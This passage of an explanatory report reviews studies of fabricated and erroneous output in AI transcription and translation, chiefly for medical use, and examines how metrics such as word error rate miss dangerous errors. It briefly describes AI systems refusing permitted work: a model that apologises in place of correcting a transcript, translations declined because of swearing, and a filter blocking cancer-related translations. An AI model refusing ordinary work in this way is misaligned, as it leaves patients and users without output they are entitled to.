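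Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead changed the decoder, without retraining the model. They recorded its internal activity on two sets of sounds without speech, one for which Whisper had written text and one for which it had correctly written nothing. They subtracted one set of activity from the other and used a standard technique from linear algebra to find the few directions that account for most of the difference. If h is the decoder's state, a list of numbers, and the rows of the matrix B are those directions, the method replaces h with h − α(hBᵀ)B. The part in brackets measures how far the state points along each direction, and α sets how much of that to remove.

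The method cut the average rate of fabricated text across three sizes of Whisper from 31.31% to 2.44% when applied to all audio. A more selective version, which acts only when Whisper already assigns some probability to there being no speech, cut it to 3.74%. However, the method also makes Whisper discard some real speech as silence. On audiobook recordings, the selective version discarded between 0.41% and 9.97% of spoken clips, depending on model size and recording difficulty.

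At the upper end of that range, the method would not be worth using for many people, because it replaces a fabrication they cannot detect with an omission they cannot detect either. Audiobook readers speak clearly and without long breaks, so people with weak voices or halting speech might have more of their speech omitted. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful passages and marking them for another transcription or human review. That seems better when the transcript is going to a doctor or a court, as long as somebody does the review.

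Both 2026 teams measured fabrication on recordings that contained no speech. The fabrications that *Careless Whisper* reported mostly came after real words, in segments where a person was talking and pausing. A fix that works on traffic noise might help much less in those segments.

Using a language model to correct a transcript can also introduce fabricated content. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to correct speech recognition output without access to the audio and return only the corrected text. When a sentence ended "from time to time by saying", one model made up a quotation to complete it: "Due to their praise of maiden pure of teeming motherhood." When given "where is the nist hotel", it returned an apology for being unable to answer the question.

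With this plain instruction, DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model from 2024, raised the character error rate on a set of Mandarin recordings from 5.06% to 53.10%. This rate counts wrong, missing and added characters as a share of the correct text, and added characters made up most of the increase. Fang and colleagues then split the task into stages, in which the model had to decide whether a sentence contained an error, locate the wrong word, compare its pronunciation with that of possible replacements, and check its own reasoning. The error rate fell to 4.69%, slightly better than with no correction. The staged process fully corrected 383 sentences but introduced errors into 98 that had been correct.

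In one of their examples, a recogniser produced "to their hask capacity", and the language model changed it to "task capacity", which the researchers list as a mistake. "Hask" is not a word, so a reader would have known that something was wrong. After the change, the text was still wrong, but the nonsense word that revealed the error was gone. AI scribes also pass a transcript through a language model, so fabrications can enter clinical notes at that step too.

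### Fabrication in translation

Older neural translation systems often fabricated text in ways obvious to anyone, by repeating a word or producing nonsense. Language models still do this occasionally. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) reproduces an output that consists of the Italian word *aspetta* ("wait") repeated well over a hundred times. Vasileva and Sim work for Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider, and classify the additions they find there by how far the added text departs from the source.

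Some outputs contain almost nothing from the source, such as an apology for declining to translate a sentence with swearing. Others contain a translation along with extra material, often a preamble like "Certainly!" The smallest additions are a word or two that fit the context. In one case, the English source contained the phrase "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation added North Korea.

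These small additions are the hardest to detect. The speaker may well have meant North Korea, which is why the addition reads so naturally. But even a true addition can misreport what somebody said, and that matters when the translation is a record of their words. If an asylum seeker says that "they" burned the house and the translation names a militia, the file contains an accusation that the asylum seeker never made.

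Software that looks for additions also has to allow for the ones good human translators make, such as spelling out an abbreviation or adding a word the other language needs. Vasileva and Sim tried a program that matches words between the source and the translation and flags any two or three consecutive words without a match. It lets single-word additions through because flagging every unmatched word would raise too many false alarms.

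### Where the figure of 33% to 60% comes from

In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested translation using only sentences on which language models had already failed. The models hallucinated at rates between 33% and nearly 60%. Voss reported these rates in November 2026, in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*, but they don't measure how often models hallucinate when translating ordinary text, such as a leaflet.

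Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, began with about four million English sentences. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each translated every sentence into one of 11 widely spoken languages, which produced about 16 million translations. Three other language models then looked for failures. Professional linguists checked the translations that at least two of these models had flagged and confirmed 5,435 failures.

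The researchers then gave the sources of those 5,435 translations to 17 models. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest failure rate, at 33.19%, and most of the others had rates between that and about 58%. ByteDance's Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small model, failed on 83.99%. These rates are useful for comparing models on difficult sentences, but not for estimating everyday performance, because the test used only sentences that had already produced failed translations.

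The same paper gives much lower figures for the text that Wu and colleagues started with. The 5,435 confirmed cases amount to about one in 3,000 of the original translations. The rate of detected failures was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts under 50 characters. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones. Very short texts give a model little context, so labels and one-line messages call for care.

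Wu and colleagues count any departure from the instruction or the source as a hallucination, including text left in English or written in the wrong language, so many of the failures were not inventions. Wrong-language output made up 69.2% of GPT-4o-mini's cases and 66.8% of Gemini's. A Japanese patient who receives a leaflet in Chinese knows at once that something is wrong. Added content, which such a reader could not detect, made up 68.8% of Qwen3-Max's cases. In one example of added content, an English speaker had written about getting a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation said that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, an online shop.

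The low rates for ordinary text could be underestimates. Wu and colleagues compared their three judging models with the linguists on the 5,435 confirmed cases, all of which the same models had flagged. The models agreed with the linguists in 94% to 100% of these cases, depending on the type of failure, but this agreement doesn't measure how many fabrications the models missed. They would be most likely to miss additions of one plausible word.

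In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) released 350,959 translations, across 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated passages. Researchers can use these to test automatic hallucination detectors against human judgement.

Rates are far higher in languages with little digital text. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* covered only translation from English into major languages. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) examined translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a language of north-eastern Bangladesh and neighbouring India. Annotators read five language models' translations of 200 sentences in each direction and found fabricated or inconsistent content in typically 15% to 17% of them, and in about 13% when the prompt included guidance on the dialect. The rate of fabrication alone must be lower, because "inconsistent"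 also covers other errors. The sentences were not chosen for difficulty, so these figures are a better guide to ordinary use than the 33% to 60%.

*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that fabrications were prevalent when language models translated into English from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, including in medical conversation. The analysis was preliminary and gives no rate. Some outputs were unrelated to the source, some matched its subject but not its content, and some translated the sentence and then added to it. Many had religious themes, and others were racist, sexist or violent. An English-speaking clinician who read such an output would have no way of knowing that the patient hadn't said it.

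## What accuracy figures measure and what they leave out

People who cannot check an output have to rely on someone else's measurement of the software's accuracy. For speech recognition, this is nearly always the word error rate. For translation, it is a rating by human judges or a score from another program. These figures are useful for comparing systems, but because they are averages over thousands of words or sentences, they are a poor guide to whether one patient's leaflet contains a dangerous mistake.

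### Word error rate

To calculate a word error rate, a person first writes a correct transcript of a recording. A program then lines up the software's output with it and counts the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). If the correct transcript has N words, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A perfect transcript scores 0. Inserted words count as errors, so a transcript full of fabricated text can score above 100%.

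Word error rate counts every word equally, so a dangerous error can score better than a harmless one. Suppose a doctor says "Do not take aspirin with warfarin", because the two drugs together can cause bleeding. If the software drops "not", the output recommends the dangerous combination, and the error rate is 1/6, or 17%. If it instead writes "Do not take the aspirin with the warfarin", the meaning is unchanged, but the two added words make the rate 2/6, or 33%.

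In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the word error rate follows clinical meaning. They collected 298 patient utterances that software had transcribed imperfectly. Some came from real phone calls after cataract surgery, transcribed by Google Chirp, and the rest from mock consultations with a family doctor, transcribed by Deepgram Nova-3. Two clinicians compared each output with the correct transcript. They judged whether reading the output alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant.

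The correlation between word error rate and the clinicians' ratings was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match. In one mock consultation, the doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat" and then described the lips, but the software transcribed "Not throat" as "not so". The word error rate was 12%, yet the clinicians rated the impact as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a sign of a severe allergic reaction. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". The word error rate there was 33%, but the clinicians saw no impact.

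The sample excluded perfect transcripts and deliberately included many bad ones, so the average word error rate was about 50%. Across all utterances, word error rate would probably correlate more strongly with clinical impact, since a perfect transcript has no errors and no clinical impact. Word error rate can separate a good recogniser from a terrible one, but it is much weaker at separating dangerous errors from harmless ones, a distinction that matters more as recognisers improve.

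None of the 28 automatic measures that Ellis and colleagues tried did well. The best had a correlation of 0.42 and used a small language model to check whether the two versions of a sentence implied each other. The researchers then gave the clinicians' task to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions they had refined on other examples. It matched the final agreed ratings in 90% of 50 test cases, while the clinicians' own first ratings matched in 94% and 80%. That is promising, but 50 cases is a small sample, and most of the team work for Ufonia, the company whose automated agent made the cataract calls. The method also needs a correct transcript for comparison, so a hospital could use it to choose between products but not to warn a patient about an error in a new transcript.

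A simpler improvement is to report errors in important words separately. *Beyond WER* (2026) notes that few studies of accented speech report how well systems recognise names and other key terms. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) looked at particular kinds of word when it tested four systems on home-care patients talking to nurses. Amazon's general transcription system had a median word error rate of 39% but got 53% of non-medical names and terms wrong, and the other three systems did worse.

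Word error rates also depend on how the testers prepare the recordings. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, tested 12 openly available models on role-played customer-service calls. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 10.7% when people had cut the calls into short utterances, and 42.9% when a program had cut the same calls every 30 seconds. A buyer who sees only the first figure could get far more errors than expected if their own software cuts recordings every 30 seconds.

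### Scores for translations

Human judges usually rate a translation on several scales. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, asked professional translators to score fluency, adequacy (whether the text is accurate, complete and appropriate), meaning and the severity of errors, each from 1 to 5. A severity score of 1 to 3 meant that an error could affect care, and translating "Changes in sensation" after surgery as "Changes in poetry" scored 2.

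Translations can average well on one scale and still contain many serious errors, because a section can convey nearly everything correctly but get one important word wrong. The software's Simplified Chinese translations averaged 4.23 out of 5 for adequacy, but 52% of the sections contained an error that could affect care.

In another method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), translators mark and classify each error. The standard formula gives a major error a penalty of 5 points, a minor error 1 and a punctuation error 0.1. This is better than counting every word equally, but a reversed instruction is still penalized only as much as five slightly awkward phrases.

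Trained judges also disagree about where the errors are. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared repeated human error markings of the same German and English translations. On a scale where 1 means that two people always marked overlapping passages, agreement was 0.51. Four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, agreed less with the humans, at 0.39 to 0.44. For omissions, which a reader who sees only the output can hardly detect, agreement was 0.36 among humans and 0.06 to 0.30 between the models and humans. Low agreement among humans makes the models' scores hard to interpret, since a model that disagrees with a human may have found an error the human missed.

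Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores. An older one, BLEU, compares the wording with a human translation and penalises correct translations that use different words. Newer "learned metrics" such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Some need no human translation for comparison, an approach called quality estimation.

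Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, found that quality-estimation metrics can rank a translation in the wrong language above the alternatives. The team produced up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents and kept the one that two such metrics ranked best. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, though about nine of these were false alarms. Of 198 translations into Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. Choosing the top score from so many candidates exposes a metric's weaknesses more than ordinary scoring would, so these figures don't measure how often translation software picks the wrong language. But on pairs of translations that people had already rated, the metrics' choice also matched the human judges' only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

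Automatic scores can be misleading about whole systems. In the 2025 round of machine translation's main annual competition, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Human translations are also an imperfect standard, since they reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that people judged.

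Large language models now do much of this scoring. Lavie et al. (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large language models were strong at ranking whole systems, but older metrics that compare the output with a human translation did better on individual passages. A hospital needs the ranking to choose a product, but a patient needs to know whether the passage in front of them is accurate. The best automatic methods for judging that depend on a human translation, which the patient doesn't have.

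### From a section to a whole document

Error rates usually describe a word, a sentence or a section, but people act on whole documents. If a share p of sections contains a serious error, a given section is free of serious errors with probability 1 − p. If errors fall independently, all n sections of a document are free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one serious error is therefore

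1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per section, a document of 20 sections has an 18% chance of containing a serious error.

Martos and colleagues counted errors by section and by document, so their results can be used to test the formula. They divided 34 discharge instructions from a Seattle children's hospital into 148 sections, an average of 4.35 each. Microsoft's Azure AI Translator made serious errors in 10 of the Spanish sections, or 6.8%. At that rate, the formula predicts serious errors in 26% of the documents. The actual figure was 8 of 34, or 23.5%. The table applies the same calculation to every language and to the professional translations.

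| Language and translator | Sections with a serious error | Documents predicted | Documents observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, software | 7% | 26% | 24% |
| Spanish, professional | 7% | 26% | 12% |
| Vietnamese, software | 41% | 90% | 82% |
| Vietnamese, professional | 14% | 47% | 38% |
| Chinese, software | 52% | 96% | 88% |
| Chinese, professional | 20% | 61% | 59% |
| Somali, software | 92% | nearly 100% | 97% |
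| Somali, professional | 13% | 45% | 32% |

For the Spanish software, the gap between prediction and result is about one document, so chance could explain it. But the prediction is too high in all eight rows, and there are two good reasons for that.

The share of sections with errors does not show how those errors are spread across documents. A translator who misunderstands an abbreviation may get it wrong each time it appears, and some documents are harder than others, so errors can be concentrated in a few documents. The professional and software translations into Spanish each had 10 faulty sections, but these fell in 4 documents for the professionals and 8 for the software.

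The other is that the documents varied in length from 76 to 1,177 words. If two documents had five sections each, and each section had a 7% chance of a serious error, each document would have a 30% chance of containing one. If one document had a single section and the other had nine, their chances would be 7% and 48%, which average 27.5%. Uneven lengths lower the average because an extra section adds less risk to a document that is already more likely to contain an error. The person with the long document still faces the higher risk. The longest instructions in Seattle would make about 15 sections even at 80 words each, and at the Spanish software's error rate they would have a 65% chance of a serious error under the formula.

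### What a small test can rule out

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations. The study tested the version available in September 2024 on four instructions in three languages, for a total of 12 translations.

Suppose the true rate of harmful translations is r. The chance of seeing none in 12 is (1 − r)¹². To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

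r = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

At 95% confidence, finding no harmful errors in 12 translations is compatible with a harmful error in more than one translation in five. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the 12 translations as independent, although they came from the same four texts. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate to 1% would take about 300 independent translations with no harmful errors.

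Small samples can also hide a difference between two translators. In Seattle, the software made serious errors in 8 Spanish documents and the professional translators in 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 34 documents, that result does not show that the two are equally safe.

### Averages across speakers and languages

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy comes from an old paper, submitted in October 2019, three years before Whisper came out. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A single average of 27% for both groups would hide this difference.

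The difference was far larger in the share of unusable transcripts. If a transcript counts as unusable when its error rate exceeds 50%, then 23% of the recordings of Black speakers produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers. The gap was just as wide when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to the part of the software that interprets sounds and recommended more varied training recordings. Error rates also varied among Black speakers. The median was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, but 20% in Rochester, New York, where speakers used fewer features of African American Vernacular English.

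In the newer tests by Beck and colleagues, the average error rate across the 12 models was 7.1% for general American English, 10.1% for African American Vernacular English, 14.6% for Chinese-accented English and 14.8% for Singaporean English. The most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had error rates of 5.0%, 7.2%, 10.3% and 10.9%, in the same order, so its rate for Singaporean English was still more than double its rate for general American English. The tests used only 10 to 16 speakers for each accent, who acted out calls, mostly in quiet homes.

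Evidence from patients is more limited. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review, cites median error rates of 50% for Black and 33% for white home-care patients with Amazon's general system. Those figures come from a study by Zolnoori and colleagues of 860 utterances from five Black and five white patients. With so few people, one patient with slurred speech could shift a group's result considerably. The direction of the gap matches the larger studies, but its size is uncertain.

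Differences between languages can be much larger than differences between accents. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) tested recognisers on young people's health conversations in Ghanaian languages. Even models adapted to each language had word error rates of 56% to 64%. In translation, the Seattle software averaged 3.53 out of 5 for error severity across four languages, with higher scores meaning less serious errors. It scored 4.66 for Spanish and 2.43 for Somali, so a hospital that saw only the average would underrate the software for Spanish-speaking families and badly overrate it for Somali-speaking ones.

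### Whether older results still apply

Studies of these systems often appear long after the tests. Wu and colleagues published their results in April 2026, 19 months after running their tests, and Google Translate has since moved to Gemini models. Readers may naturally discount such results because they assume newer software is better.

Speech recognition is probably becoming more accurate for many speakers. In a 2020 study, Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 15% for white speakers and 27% for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR has error rates of 5.0% for general American and 7.2% for African American Vernacular English. These figures are only loosely comparable because the recordings differ and the groups are defined differently, but both the error rates and the relative gap appear to have shrunk.

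A new version can be worse for some users even if its average improves. In the call-centre tests, moving from Whisper large-v2 to large-v3 cut the average error rate from 16.0% to about 15%. Without the Indian English speakers, whose error rate fell from 33.0% to 11.9%, the average would have risen. The newer version was worse for seven of the fourteen accents, including Mexican (14.3% to 18.4%) and South African (16.2% to 19.1%).

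In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings to see how the gap in error rates between a standard accent and the accent with the most errors changed over time. The gap shrank reliably in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. The largest setback, for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, was 65 percentage points when Meta's MMS followed a version of Whisper.

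That comparison is a little unfair to newer software in general. MMS came from a different company, which built it to cover more languages, and a hospital would choose the best available system, not the newest. But the usual tests may not help it choose well. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported for these models accounted for accent diversity. NVIDIA's Canary model had an error rate of about 5% on a leading public benchmark and nearly twice that for speakers with Cantonese and Nkore accents.

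*GigaSpeechBench* (2026) tested models on newly collected recordings, which they could not have seen in training, and found substantial differences in accuracy between standard English and six other accents. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that every model tested did much worse on Nepali speakers than its developer had reported for a standard set of audiobook recordings. Some of that drop could come from the change of material rather than the accent.

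Tests and metrics also go out of date. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere describe WMT24++, a translation test covering 55 languages and dialects, as mostly "solved" by the best systems, so high scores on it no longer distinguish them. For their main comparison, they also replaced the metrics xCOMET and MetricX with GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge, because the two metrics no longer match human ratings well.

An old error rate is therefore weak evidence about a current system, and the rate could have risen or fallen for a particular group. Even a large drop in the error rate per section, though, produces a proportionally smaller drop in the share of documents with an error. Suppose a current system makes serious errors in 20% of Vietnamese sections, half the rate of the Seattle software. By the same formula, about 62% of documents of the same average length would still contain a serious error, or somewhat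 fewer if the errors cluster.

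## Translation for patients

Patients leaving hospital usually take home written discharge instructions, which cover what medicine to take, what to watch for and when to come back. Most tests of machine translation in medicine have used written text, most often discharge instructions. Researchers have studied spoken translation far less, even though a doctor with a phone can start using it in seconds.

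### Written instructions

The early studies, done before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, tested Google Translate. In one that Wu and colleagues cite in their work on emergency departments, 94% of the Spanish translations were accurate, 90% of the Tagalog, 82% of the Chinese, 67.5% of the Farsi and 55% of the Armenian. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* describes another study, which used counselling information for the 100 drugs most often prescribed in the United States. In that study, 77% of the Chinese translations were accurate, 54% of the Arabic and only 38% of the Spanish, and 29% of the errors were clinically significant or potentially life-threatening. Accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the type of text and the marking scheme, so a good Spanish score on one kind of document does not guarantee a good score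 on another.

The Seattle study by Martos and colleagues, published in September 2025, used 34 instruction sheets that a children's hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024. The hospital chose Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated neural translation model, over a large language model from the same company. Its language staff preferred the translator's output in a small trial, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would hallucinate. The team then tried to improve the software with professionally translated leaflets, using 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Only the Vietnamese translations improved. Microsoft did not offer this option for Somali.

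The 34 sheets contained 148 sections. Professional translators scored each section without knowing which version came from the software, and the same person scored both versions of a sheet. In Spanish, the software matched the human translators, with errors that could affect care in 7% of sections. In Somali, the software's rate was 92%, compared with 13% for the human translators. In Vietnamese, the rates were 41% and 14%, but the software's rate comes from the customised model, so a hospital using the standard product might have had a higher rate.

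One of the sheets was about a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach. The translation read "make sure the test tube is in the right place before each feeding". A parent who has used the tube for weeks would probably work out what this meant. An error in an asthma plan was harder to catch, because nothing on the page would have shown a parent that an instruction was missing. The original said that a child in the "yellow zone", who is starting to feel unwell, should take rescue medication as well as the usual medicines. The translation kept the line about not feeling good but dropped the medicines.

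The professional translators' error rates are worrying in themselves. In Vietnamese, Chinese and Somali, between one in eight and one in five of their sections had an error that could affect care, and hospitals treat professional translation as the safe option. Only one person scored each section, and trained judges often disagree, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion. The same must be true of some of the software's errors, though disagreement could hardly explain an error rate of 92%.

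Evidence from late 2024 gives little reason to think a large language model would have done better in Somali. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested the November 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o on 20 real instructions from another children's hospital. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations without knowing their source. ChatGPT did worst in Somali and Armenian. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional ones. When raters chose between ChatGPT's Armenian translation and two versions that a linguist had written or corrected, they picked ChatGPT's 5% of the time. Armenian had also come last in the older Google Translate study, so its problems persisted despite the change in technology.

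ChatGPT-4o scored 3.6 in Bengali and the professional translators scored 3.5, although researchers usually count Bengali among the languages with too little digital text. The amount of digital text is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model will translate, and a hospital would have to test each language it plans to use.

Wu and colleagues tested tools from September 2024 by having one professional translator per language assess the tools' translations of four short emergency instructions. The translators found nothing harmful in ChatGPT-4's translations. For Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot alike, they found potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian translations, one of the four Portuguese ones, and none of the Vietnamese ones.

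The clean result in Vietnamese is surprising given Seattle's 41%, because each of the four instructions was at least as long as a typical Seattle section. Better software may explain part of the difference. The texts were also easier, since a doctor wrote them for the study and colleagues refined them, whereas Seattle used sheets that staff had sent home with families. The two studies also defined potential harm differently. The emergency department translators counted unexplained acronyms and unfamiliar jargon as potentially harmful, though an English-speaking patient might encounter those in the original too.

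The best result for software comes from a conference abstract, *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (May 2026). The researchers picked 53 real instructions at random and left the spelling mistakes in. Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o and professional medical interpreters each translated them into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese, and other professionals scored all 477 translations blind. Both programs were "non-inferior" to the interpreters in all three languages for adequacy, meaning and severity of errors. Raters often mistook machine translations for human ones.

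"Non-inferior" means that the software's average score was not worse than the human one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin here was half a point on a five-point scale, while the Seattle study allowed only 0.2. The wider margin doesn't fully explain the different result, because the Seattle software's Chinese translations would have failed the half-point test too, on every scale. A better product could be the reason, but ChatGPT-4o's Chinese translations generally got lower ratings than the professional linguists' work in the study by Brewster and colleagues. The human translations may also have been weaker, since interpreters mainly work with speech, not documents. The abstract reports no significant difference in how often clinically significant errors occurred, but it gives no rates, so a hospital cannot tell from it how many families would have received a translation containing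 one.

Kong, Fernandez and colleagues also found good results in Chinese. In their 2025 study, *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese discharge instructions. *Beyond translation*, the review of AI interpreting, reports that the study found lower accuracy in Russian, about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of instruction sets. Russian has an enormous amount of digital text, and the review suggests that the language's complexity explains the lower accuracy.

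### Newer language models

Most of these results are for software from 2023 or 2024, and new papers do not always cover newer systems. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, published in April 2026, tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Gemma-2-27B) on summaries of consultations.

Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, tested four more recent models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, as they stood in late 2025. The models translated 22 leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages, then back into English. A program called LaBSE turned the original and the back-translated English into lists of numbers and scored how close the lists were, with 1 for a perfect match. The models averaged between 0.921 and 0.987. The scores for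 Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which have little digital text, were about the same as for Spanish.

An earlier study of ChatGPT and Google Translate found significantly more clinically significant errors in their Haitian Creole translations than in professional ones. Anyaegbuna and colleagues suggest that the models of 2025 may have closed much of that gap, which would help Haitian patients. But no bilingual person read the translations in their study, and the researchers warn that scores of the kind they used may miss an invented dose, or "take" where the original has "do not take".

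The human translations are another reason for caution. When the models translated professional translations of the same leaflets back into English, the results scored between 0.92 and 0.94, well below Claude Opus 4.5's 0.987 for its own translations. It seems likelier that the model scored higher because machines translate more literally, which makes the original wording easier to recover, than because it translates better than professionals. When the researchers compared the models' output directly with the professional versions, using the automatic measure COMET, languages with plenty of digital text did score higher after all than those with little, at 0.879 against 0.837.

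Anyaegbuna and colleagues give two more reasons to trust the results. First, the four models, each from a different company, produced very similar translations. Agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but models trained on much of the same internet text can make the same mistake. Second, when the team shuffled the sentences and repeated the test, the scores did not change significantly in 83% of the combinations of model and language. They ran this check because the leaflets are public, so the models may have seen the professional translations in training. Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%, which may be a sign of some memorisation. Discharge notes written for one patient cannot have been in the training data, and they are messier than a published leaflet.

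In the study, a content filter also blocked two of Kimi K2's 176 translations, probably because of words for body parts or diseases. Patients can at least see when a translation is refused, but someone asking about cervical cancer could be left without one.

CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, describes a 2026 study that compared automatic scores with clinicians' reviews of AI-translated Spanish discharge instructions. The automatic scores missed instructions that the software had reversed or left out. Anyaegbuna and colleagues had warned of this failure, and it happened even in Spanish, which is usually the easiest case.

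Other results for Spanish are better. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (January 2026), reviewers including interpreters examined 100 instructions translated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They flagged one, because its vocabulary varies between Spanish-speaking countries. If none of the 100 contained a dangerous error, the true rate of such errors in that hospital's texts is probably below 3%.

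In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (August 2026), Gemini, DeepSeek and ChatGPT each translated five breast scan reports for patients. None of the 15 translations confused left with right, though 15 is too few to rule out a serious error rate. Fifty evaluators gave the three tools quite different scores, with Gemini highest and ChatGPT lowest, although all three had the same prompt. ChatGPT had come first in the 2024 emergency department test. A hospital that picks a product by reputation may therefore choose the wrong one for its patients' language, or one that other products soon outperform.

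### Spoken consultations

Software that translates speech must first recognise the words, and people talk less tidily than they write. Feinberg and colleagues' early-2026 test of Google Translate's voice mode used 14 passages from real doctors' appointments, averaging 78.5 words each, with the "ums" and false starts left in. A researcher read each passage aloud to the app, which translated it into six languages, and interpreters translated the original recordings. After the translations were translated back into English, two researchers marked the differences from the original, and a clinician decided which differences mattered medically.

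| Language | Passages with a clinically significant error, Google Translate (of 14) | The same, interpreter (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All six (of 84) | 28 (33.3%) | 4 (4.8%) |

In one passage, a doctor wanted to check for autoimmune disease and explained it as the body attacking itself. The translation was advice to do some laboratory tests and "any self-prevention". It omitted the disease, and the patient would have heard something harmless and slightly odd instead.

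Three of the four interpreter errors came from the Amharic interpreter, who also made wording mistakes in more passages than the app did (9 against 6). The interpreters had completed four-week training courses and worked locally, but none held national certification. A patient's safety depends partly on which interpreter they get. In this study, using an interpreter was far safer than using the app for Burmese but barely safer for Amharic.

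The study is small, and its design biases the results in different directions. A researcher reading aloud into a phone is easier to understand than a doctor talking across an examination room, which should have helped the app. But translating nearly 80 words at once is a severe test, and a sensible doctor would use the app one sentence at a time. The interpreters worked from recordings, so they could not ask the doctor what was meant, as they would in a real appointment.

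Scoring through back-translation adds errors of its own, but these probably do not explain the main result, because the interpreters' Arabic, Swahili and Burmese translations had no clinically significant errors when scored the same way. The marking is more of a concern. After the two researchers had checked that they agreed on a sample, one marked the app's passages and the other marked the interpreters'. The clinician did not know which passages came from the app, but saw only those the researchers had marked as wrong, so a stricter marker on the app's side would have widened the gap. With 14 passages per language, the Spanish result of two errors against none could easily be due to chance. The overall difference of 28 against 4 is too large to be chance, though the exact ratio deserves little weight.

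The language model GPT-4o did much better than Google Translate in the Chinese-to-Japanese study, which used 20 consultations recorded at a hospital in Taiwan between December 2024 and November 2025. The researchers used both systems between April and September 2025, and eight medical interpreters scored a selection of the translated remarks from 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for Google Translate. UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app that mostly uses Google's technology for translation, also had a median of 2.

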